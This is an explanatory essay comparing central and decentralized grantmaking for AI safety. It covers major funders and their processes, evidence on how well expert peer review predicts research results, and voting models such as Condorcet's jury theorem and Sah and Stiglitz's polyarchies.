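# Decentralized and central grantmaking for AI safety

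## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a grantmaking method must do

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because it acts in ways its developers did not intend. AI companies pay for some of this work, and much of the rest depends on donors, who choose which projects to back. In central grantmaking, one organisation's staff choose the grants and are accountable for them under a common standard. In decentralized grantmaking, many people or bodies choose grants separately, even if their money comes from one source.

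The choice between decentralized and central grantmaking matters more as the sums grow. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, the largest in the field, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

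### The work, and why it depends on gifts

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides it into two problems, which are preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Governance work concerns the rules and institutions around AI. It includes drafting standards, testing models for regulators, and studying whether controls built into computer chips could enforce an agreement.

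Nonprofit laboratories, university groups, think tanks and individuals living on small grants do most of the AI safety work that donors pay for. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, is fairly typical of the larger recipients. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, with funding commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

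Such groups rely on gifts mainly because the people who benefit from their work don't pay for it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of public data on AI models, which governments and journalists use but companies have little commercial reason to produce. Regulators could pay for governance work but often lack the means. According to Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, the European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but too little capacity, and donor-funded nonprofits have stepped in. Some safety work can be sold, however. Theorem, which develops tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit and became a startup.

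### The main funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its program officers, the employees who investigate and recommend grants, mostly seek out projects themselves. It is close to being the single buyer of AI safety work, a comparison that *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* takes from economics.

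Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs several funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises applications and evaluations, and donors then make the gifts. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, early grants. EA Funds, the arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism that housed it, counts more than 820 grants by the fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The fund closed in August 2026, and EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. On the website Manifund, projects post public proposals, and regrantors, who are individuals with their own budgets, decide what to support.

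Governments pay for a smaller share, often jointly with companies. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which offers researchers up to £1 million each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the fund totals about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

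The dollar figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not known | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not known | $100M |
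| Astralis Foundation | not known | not known | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not known | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | few | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | not known | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
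| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | not known | not known | £27M (first round, 60 projects) |

Excluding the Alignment Project, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and about 54% of the 2026 forecasts. These shares are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because the forecasts vary in quality. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

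Totals also depend on what one counts. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient covers two whole funds, including some work outside AI, while Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a 2025 article in Transformer, an outlet funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, uses a much narrower definition and puts Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight the year before at about $12 million. On that definition, public money looks large. Safeguarded AI, a single programme at the British research agency ARIA, has £59 million, though that is its whole budget, not one year's spending.

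### Three questions inside one word

A grantmaking method can be central or decentralized on three separate questions: who supplies the money, who chooses the grants, and who may propose a project.

The people who fund grants can be different from the people who recommend or choose them. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, and Tallinn was the only funder (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which Longview is now closing, had a small staff who chose grants on behalf of many donors. The title of *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* suggests that there were some 2,000 of them.

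Funders also differ in who can propose a project. Anyone can post one on Manifund. SFF takes applications from charities and companies, but it cannot recommend money for an individual who lacks a sponsoring charity. Coefficient has moved toward finding projects and founders itself, and its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had to close an open call to free up time for this search. EA Funds argues that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for. One example in favour of open applications is Neuronpedia, a tool for examining the inner workings of AI models. It started as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it.

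The main methods answer the three questions as follows.

| Method | Who supplies the money | Who chooses | Who may propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program officers (Coefficient Giving) | mainly one foundation | staff | mostly projects that staff seek out, plus some open calls |
| Regranting (Manifund) | one or several donors | individual regrantors, each alone | anyone |
| S-process (SFF) | one or two main donors | about a dozen evaluators, combined by an algorithm | charities, companies and sponsored projects |
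| Quadratic funding | a sponsor's matching pool, plus small donors | the small donors, whose gifts steer the pool by a formula | projects that the organiser admits |
| Participatory grantmaking | usually a foundation | people whom the grants are meant to serve | varies, often members of the same community |
| Science crowdfunding | many individual donors | the same donors | researchers, subject to the platform's screening |

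The definitions of central and decentralized grantmaking above depend on the middle question, who chooses. By that standard, every method in the table except the first is decentralized. The S-process is only partly decentralized, because the funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

Having more people choose grants does not by itself diversify the sources of money. According to Manifund's figures for SFF's 2026 main round, $34.10 million came from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz, who also funds most of Coefficient's grants. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, a new platform that runs a version of the S-process. A project that Coefficient turns down can now be considered by different judges and still receive money from the same donor. This helps if Coefficient's judges were wrong, but it doesn't protect projects against the donor losing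 interest in the field.

### Four tests for a method

The most important test is the quality of a method's choices, meaning how much net good its grants do per dollar compared with what the same money would have done under another method. The other three tests concern ways a method can go wrong, which are easier to observe.

Capture happens when a group that benefits from funding decisions controls them. In a field this small, it can happen without bad faith. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund sent much of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which one of them had started, Lightcone waived its 5% in fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but thought the larger problem was that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them.

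A grantmaking method has popularity bias if it tends to reward being well known or well liked more than being valuable. EA Funds argues that donors acting alone tend to find organisations with communications staff and established networks, which on average need additional money least. EA Funds made this argument while asking for donations to a fund, but the mechanism is still plausible. It should be strongest where many people each give a little and none has reason to investigate for long.

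The last test is how well a method uses scattered knowledge. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people have specialist knowledge or contacts that let them spot a few good opportunities, which a central staff would have to discover one by one. Coefficient, for example, says it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had raised the returns to technical safety research. It says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund with about one full-time employee, was already making grants in that area.

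These tests conflict. The person who knows most about an obscure project is often a friend or collaborator of the people running it, so a method that relies on their knowledge also lets in conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with a connection leaves judges who know the applicants mainly by reputation, which favours well-known applicants.

### Why quality is hard to measure

The results of AI safety work are harder to measure than those of a vaccination programme, whose funder can count vaccinations. Alignment research often concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, and a government may take years to adopt a policy proposal. Funders therefore report intermediate signs of success. Coefficient points out that safety testers use Cybench, a test of AI hacking ability whose development it funded. It also cites MATS, a research training programme it supports, which reports that 80% of its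 alumni work in AI safety and security. These are real results, but they show that people used the work or stayed in the field, not that a catastrophe became less likely.

Luck makes the problem worse. EA Funds expects payoffs to follow a power law, with most grants achieving little and an occasional success making up for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that one grant in a hundred is a great success under one method and two in a hundred under another, so the second method is twice as good. If each makes 88 grants, the number SFF made in 2025, there is still a roughly 42% chance that the better method has no more great successes than the worse one. A single year's record would therefore be weak evidence about which to prefer, even if everyone could recognise the successes immediately.

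Some grants may also do harm. Safety research can help developers build more powerful systems, and clumsy advocacy can turn officials or the public against a cause. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's rounds set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net effect was disputed. Counting publications or users will not resolve a disagreement among informed people about whether a project's effect is positive or negative.

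A grant's counterfactual impact, meaning what it changed compared with what would have happened without it, is also hard to measure. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, the same year FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders. If SFF had declined, another funder might have filled the gap, in which case the grant's real effect was to free that funder's money for something else. But $719,000 of the recommendation was a matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave, so it may have drawn in money that FAR.AI would not otherwise have received. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, Coefficient's statement that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants is an informed estimate, made by an organisation that wants more donors to enter the field.

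Donors who cannot measure results tend to rely on grantmakers they trust. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the organisation generally favours pooled funds run by specialists because impact in this area is hard to measure, and that it chose to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund after an evaluation in 2023. When that fund closed, its managers retired the name because, in the view of the manager who wrote the announcement, its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If that is right, a comparison between two funds mixes the effect of the method with the skill of the people choosing the grants. Separating them would require a trial in which comparable judges assess the same applications under each method, and the results would take a long time to appear.

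## How a central funder chooses grants, and how well experts pick

Coefficient Giving is the main example of central grantmaking in AI safety. A specialist in the field does most of the judging, and a few colleagues check that judgement. Science funders have relied on expert judgement for much longer, and researchers have measured how well it predicts results. AI safety has no comparable body of evidence, so the science studies are the best guide to how far to trust a small group of experts.

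### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a typical grant into five stages. In the first, called "strong interest", an investigator (usually a program officer) finds a promising person or organisation, talks to them, and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This is meant to settle obvious doubts before the applicant spends much time. Investigators often skip this stage for renewals and for proposals submitted through an open call.

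The investigator then asks what the project would do, what could go wrong, and how the group would use a larger or smaller sum. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Afterward, the investigator sends a fuller write-up to the approvers, who often decide within a week or two.

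Coefficient generally sends a grant recommendation to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures, instead of paying the grant directly. That entity or partner carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's approvers accepted have received money, so in practice the approvers decide which grants are funded. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the United States. After payment, the investigator commonly checks in about every six months. Coefficient does not require written reports by default, but a renewal requires a new investigation, which looks mainly at progress since the last grant.

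In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner explains that the foundation gives one person so much weight because grants that rest on specialist knowledge, rather than easily checked evidence, are hard to fund if many people have to understand the case for them. A 2017 update to that post sets out a "50/40/10 rule" for how far a program officer may depart from what senior staff believe. Senior staff must understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they need only be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% is discretionary and needs only basic checks that the grants do not create risks for the foundation.

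### What changed by September 2026

Under the procedure that Open Philanthropy published before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, senior leadership and the investigator decided on each grant together. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and staff had cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the foundation's bar for funding. In its most striking example, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The money was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

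These changes allow the foundation to spend much more. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Coefficient says it is hurrying mainly because its leaders think AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, and because they want organisations to start growing before a possible wave of new donations.

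Individual grants have also grown. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double Coefficient's support for Epoch over the previous four years.

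It isn't clear how much the shorter procedure lowers the quality of grant decisions. An approver who reads the investigator's write-up sees the project largely as the investigator does, and is more likely to notice a gap in the argument than a fact the investigator missed. Extra sign-offs of this kind may therefore have added less protection than one would expect from their number. But a shorter investigation also gives the investigator less time to find the relevant facts.

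### The Resolution grant

A central funder can make grants that small funders cannot afford. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does theoretical and experimental alignment research. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base amount alone is about three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave across 88 grants in 2025.

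A hundred small grants would not have bought the same thing. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers from different areas working in close teams, with enough computing power for AI models to do part of the theoretical work. It also intends to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. Few people would leave a good job for an organisation that had raised only a tenth of its budget, and a donor who could supply only a tenth would worry that others might not follow. Coefficient removed both problems by committing the whole sum, which took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Smaller donors could in principle do the same by pledging together, but someone would have to organise them and they would have to agree.

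The structure also limits Coefficient's losses, since it does not owe the last $52 million if hiring fails or the work needs less computing power. Resolution will use a small part of the base to fund outside research and shared infrastructure, so the grant's effects are not purely central.

Still, if Resolution's base grant achieves nothing, the loss would be about three times the total that the Long-Term Future Fund has ever granted.

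### The case for central choice

The simplest argument for a central staff is that it can compare proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* reports that the foundation has formally investigated more than 5,000 grants since 2012, across all its causes. Someone who sees five proposals a year can say which of the five is best, but not whether any of them is better than what other funders are seeing. A central staff can judge every proposal by the same standard. This works best when the proposals are for the same kind of work, because comparing a think tank with a laboratory requires a shared measure of how much each reduces the risk of catastrophe, and no one has a good one.

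Central staff can also handle information that applicants would not make public, such as a dispute between founders or a plan to approach a government. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants but makes exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for example for people working in sensitive political environments. Confidentiality is an advantage of having few decision-makers, so a single regrantor could also keep a secret, but regrantors usually lack a legal team and colleagues with whom they can discuss it.

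Coordination is a stronger argument for one large staff. Program officers who know a whole field can notice that an organisation is missing and help create it. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient looks for people to found ambitious AI safety projects, and it thinks many of the best candidates now work at AI companies. A central funder can also decline a project that might do harm, whereas with many separate funders the project can go ahead if just one of them likes it.

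The last argument is accountability. One organisation makes the decision, a named employee investigates, and the written case can be reviewed if the grant fails. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to disclose close relationships and can exclude them from a decision. But this is mostly accountability to donors and managers. Toner wrote in a 2017 update that the foundation had stopped writing in detail about every grant, so outsiders can usually learn who received money but not why. They learn even less about the proposals it rejected, which are the ones that would reveal a blind spot.

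### Insularity and blind spots

Critics of AI safety funders say that grantmakers come from the same small community as the people they fund, have little experience of mainstream philanthropy, and judge proposals too informally. Some rejected applicants complain that they received no scores or benchmarks and could not tell what would have changed the decision. The critics want written rubrics that award points for specific achievements, like those used by many government programmes. A grantmaker who merely liked a project would then have to misstate the facts to give it a high score.

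Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed criteria that included the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and plan for reducing catastrophic risk. Staff applied these criteria "holistically", without published weights, and most applicants rejected at the first stage could expect no feedback. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety, issued under Coefficient's former name, Open Philanthropy, had a budget of about $40 million. It named 21 research areas and described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

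That technical call also set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The following year, Coefficient's largest safety grant went to an organisation that aims to develop one. The change of mind may have been sensible, since Resolution argues that AI models have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. But a researcher with such an idea in early 2025 would have benefited from having another funder to ask.

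A single decision at a central funder can also close off a whole area. Coefficient Giving closed the AI governance call in January 2026 to free up staff time. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning stopped taking applications on February 7. Eighteen days later, the foundation announced that it was winding down the fund behind that call and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Both decisions may have been right, but they would have mattered less to applicants if several funders of similar size had worked in the same areas.

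The foundation has replies to most of these charges. It says its staff disagree with one another, and it expected many strong governance applicants to hold views that differed significantly from those of most staff. It sometimes consults outside advisers, and it can pass proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists. On informality, Toner argues that good grants often require informed judgement because there is no track record or firm evidence to score. Staff have little time to give feedback, but the calls for proposals limited the work that rejected applicants lost by requiring only 300 words (technical safety) or about an hour's work (governance) at the first stage. According to the conflict policy, close ties to grantees can also give staff useful context.

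The criticism that Coefficient chooses grants informally is easier to answer than the criticism that its staff have blind spots, because rubrics also have limits and applicants can learn to write for them. An officer's discretionary budget helps a project that the officer likes and senior staff doubt, but not one that nobody on the staff knows or values. Other philanthropists who rely on Coefficient's recommendations hear about the same projects from the same people.

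### How well expert scores predict results

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score applications for medical research. In 2015, Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better scores produced more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues later re-examined the study.

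Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data that scored in the top 20 percent, because the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant about 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

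The two findings are compatible because experts can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can barely rank the strong ones. The exception is that grants in the top two percent or so earned significantly more citations than the rest. The 1% figure also doesn't measure the overall value of peer review, since any correlation shrinks when the sample includes only proposals with similar scores. Both studies cover only funded grants, and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have produced, so neither study tests the panels' most important decision, which is which proposals to fund.

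Experts also disagree with each other, especially about good proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may exist because reviewers who consider most applications unfundable will often agree on a rejection by chance.

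*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications rather than from who happened to review them. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single reviewer. Averaging the three to five reviews that applications typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching the usual standard of 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

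Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. Specialists aren't necessarily worse judges, since they may notice real problems that others miss or receive the hardest applications. Reviewers with a more thorough role disagreed about 6% less. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsh or generous, so replacing a few people would not remove it. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only incremental gains, which is modest support for the critics' rubrics.

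*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Germany's Volkswagen Foundation put 140 proposals from a 2024 call through both a central process and a decentralized one. In the central process, the foundation's usual one, staff removed about half of the proposals and a panel of eight experts judged the rest. In the decentralized process, 323 applicants and co-applicants scored one another's proposals. Each proposal got about ten reviews, and an algorithm assigned reviewers so that nobody judged a proposal from their own institution.

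The panel picked eleven proposals and the applicants picked ten, but only three were on both lists. Random picks would have overlapped by fewer than one on average, so the two groups agreed a little about quality. The applicants' list was also unstable. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly drew new random samples of the applicants' reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the original ten winners won again. The trial does not show which list was better, because the projects have not had time to produce results.

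### Drawing lots among good proposals

If experts cannot rank good proposals, a funder could ask them only to screen applications. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and that the funder then choose among those at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used such a partial lottery for some grants since 2013.

In 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of awarding its small research grants by lottery. Its fellows first check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the lottery picks from those that do. The Academy wanted a simpler, more transparent process and less work for its assessors. It has since extended the trial.

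The early results of the British Academy's lottery mostly concern who applies. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for and winning the £10,000 grants. The Academy's chief executive said rejected applicants were also more willing to accept the outcome. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, found a significant rise in applicants, which was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian scholars. Emond works for the Academy, and other things may have changed when the lottery began. A plausible explanation for the rise is that people who expect a panel to overlook them see better odds in a draw.

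The lottery's benefits would be saved time and a wider range of applicants. The evidence above doesn't show that it funds better research, and there is no reason to expect it to if the qualifying proposals really are indistinguishable.

### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety grantmakers very probably find it as hard to rank good proposals as medical scientists do, because they also have to predict the results of research and they get less feedback. So it makes sense for a funder to spend its effort rejecting bad or harmful projects and recognising the few exceptional ones, and to spend little on ranking the rest. Coefficient's quicker approval of grants clearly above its bar fits this advice.

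However, the NIH figures may understate how well program officers can choose grants. A panel scores a written application, while a program officer can question the applicant for weeks and ask for a different plan. An officer can also start with a smaller grant and observe a year of work, which is usually a better guide than a proposal. The AI governance call typically offered new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible larger renewal once there was evidence of success. A funder that commits $108 million to a new organisation at the start has less evidence to judge by, although the founders' earlier work provides some.

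Agreement among program officers would not show how well they pick grants either. People who trained together and read the same papers may well agree more often than the Norwegian reviewers did, but they may also make the same mistakes.

Lotteries make sense only where a funder has many small, similar and harmless proposals, such as requests for money to retrain or to run a short research project. They would not suit an organisation like Resolution, which had no close equivalents to draw against, and they would be dangerous unless experts first removed projects that might do harm. A lottery among borderline applicants would also let the funder measure what the grants changed by comparing winners with losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's lottery in this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8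 years. An AI safety funder would need a far larger group if most of the value comes from rare successes.

The science studies concern the limits of expert judgement, which regrantors and S-process recommenders also rely on, so they do not show that decentralized grantmaking is better. But the Volkswagen trial suggests a drawback of relying on one dominant funder. Its two processes picked 18 different proposals between them, and either process alone would have missed at least seven. A second set of judges can therefore find projects worth funding that Coefficient's staff turned down, even if those judges are no better at choosing.

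## When several independent judges do better than one

A second set of judges will fund some bad projects that the first set was right to reject. Whether the extra judges help depends on how harmful it is to fund a bad project compared with rejecting a good one, and on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Economists and philosophers have modelled both questions, and people on both sides of the argument about central funding rely on their results.

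### Knowledge that a central staff lacks

The classic argument for decentralized choice comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy. He thought the answer depended on which arrangement made fuller use of what people already know. Much of that knowledge is about particular circumstances rather than science, such as a machine standing idle or a worker whose skills nobody is using. A shipper can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. These facts change quickly and drop out of the statistics that reach a central planner, so Hayek wanted decisions that depend on them left to the "man on the spot".

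AI safety has plenty of this local knowledge. A supervisor knows which students finish what they start. An engineer at an AI company may know that a colleague would leave to found a nonprofit if someone covered the first six months. Hayek thought such knowledge was also useful when its holder actively cooperated in someone else's decision, and a program officer can learn these things by asking, but only if the officer knows whom to ask.

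Hayek's argument is weaker for scientific knowledge. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command such knowledge best, though someone would still have to choose the experts. Judging a new theory of alignment is more like assessing science than like noticing a local fact, such as that a steamer is half empty.

Hayek's argument also relies on prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why it is scarce. A regrantor has no price from which she could learn that the $50,000 she is about to give one researcher would do more good elsewhere. People who choose grants separately can coordinate only by talking to each other. Hayek's argument therefore gives donors a good reason to let well-placed people find and propose projects, but a weaker reason to let those people decide alone.

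### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one was right doesn't change the odds for the others. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, because independent errors tend to cancel out, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of eleven 75%.

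The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who are right on most questions may still be usually wrong about a particular type of question, such as one where the evidence is misleading. On those questions, a majority of independent voters is more likely to be wrong than a single voter. Suppose a project is excellent but so unusual that each judge has only a 30% chance of approving it. A majority of three independent judges would approve it about 22% of the time. If one approval out of three were enough, the project would be approved about 66% of the time.

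Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that adding weaker judges can also do harm. If an expert who is right 80% of the time joins a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 70% of the time. Giving better judges more weight would solve this problem, but a funder would first have to know who the better judges are.

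### One approval or two

The jury theorem treats all mistakes as equally bad. A funder can make two different mistakes, rejecting a good project and funding a bad one, and one may be much worse than the other. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models the two separately. Each of n judges says yes or no to a project, and the organisation funds it if at least k say yes. If each judge independently approves a project with probability p, the chance of funding is the sum, over j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of n. The judges are better than chance, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones.

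In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one judge approves it. A field with several separate funders works roughly this way, because an applicant rejected by one funder can try another. The S-process also leans toward polyarchy, since one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. In a hierarchy, a project must win approval at every level. Coefficient Giving's investigator and approver form a two-level hierarchy.

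Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each judge approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Two independent judges both reject a good proposal 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so an "either of two" rule funds the other 84%. The table gives the average value per proposal when a good proposal is worth 10.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Value if a bad project costs 1 | Value if a bad project costs 20 |
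|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 20% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Either of two | 84% | 36% | 4.02 | 0.6 |
| Both of two | 36% | 4% | 1.78 | 1.4 |

"Either" is clearly best if failures do little harm, and "both" is best if they do a lot. In this example, the three rules are equally good when the harm from a bad project is 15, so "both" is better only if a bad project does more than one and a half times as much harm as a good project does good.

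The break-even point depends heavily on how common good projects are. It falls from 15 to about 1.7 if only one proposal in ten is good, but returns to about 15 if one in a hundred is good and that one is worth 1,000. Someone who expects a few grants to produce most of the value therefore has reason to fund a proposal that only one judge approves, even if most proposals are poor.

These figures assume that the funder can pay for everything it approves. "Either" funds 60% of proposals and "both" funds 20%. When a bad project has a value of −1, the average funded project is worth 8.9 under "both" and 6.7 under "either". A funder with more good applicants than money should therefore require both judges to approve, even if failures are harmless. The case for funding projects on a single approval gets stronger as donations grow faster than the supply of good projects.

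Stricter rules also take more of the judges' time, a factor central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. If the second judge reviews a proposal only when the first judge's answer doesn't settle the decision, the "either" rule needs about 2.7 evaluations per grant and the "both" rule needs 7. This difference matters because experienced AI safety grantmakers are scarce.

### Five judges

With five judges, a funder can choose rules between the two extremes. The same assumptions give these results:

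| Approvals needed out of five | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Value if a bad project costs 1 | Value if a bad project costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% | 4.61 | −1.77 |
| 2 | 91% | 26% | 4.43 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 68% | 6% | 3.38 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.7% | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The pattern is easier to understand in terms of odds. A yes is three times as likely for a good project as for a bad one (0.6 against 0.2), so each yes triples the odds that the project is good. Each no halves them. If the odds start even, one yes and four noes leave them at 3 to 16. When the loss from a bad project is a tenth of the gain from a good one, the funder gains on average from any project with odds better than 1 to 10, so one yes is enough. When the loss is twice the gain, the odds must be better than 2 to 1. Two yeses out of five give only 9 to 8 and three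 give 27 to 4, so the project needs at least three.

Requiring two approvals looks like a sensible compromise when nobody is sure how harmful failures are. It gives up very little if failures do little harm, and it avoids the large losses that a one-approval rule causes if they do a lot. Requiring all five judges to approve does badly in both cases because it rejects nearly everything.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals to require rises as a committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. A foundation that keeps adding approvers and still requires all of them to agree will eventually be too strict.

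### Judges who make the same mistakes

All of these figures depend on the judges erring independently. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. AI safety grantmakers, who often share training and contacts, are an obvious case.

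Five judges who always agree make the same decisions as a single judge, funding 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones under any of the five rules. If they always agree on half of the proposals and judge the rest independently, they lose half the benefit of having five judges. In the example with harmful failures, this lowers the value of majority voting from 2.83 to 1.92, compared with 1.0 for a single judge.

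Agreement among similar judges is also weaker evidence. If each judge is three times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, five independent approvals raise the odds that a project is good from even to 243 to 1, but five approvals from judges who always think alike raise them only to 3 to 1.

Like-minded judges do make a one-approval rule safer. Five independent judges between them approve 67% of bad projects, while five identical judges approve only 20%, because they all turn down the same ones. A close-knit group of funders is therefore at less risk from one over-optimistic member than a diverse group is. Its greater risk is that all its members will overlook the same good project or back the same bad one.

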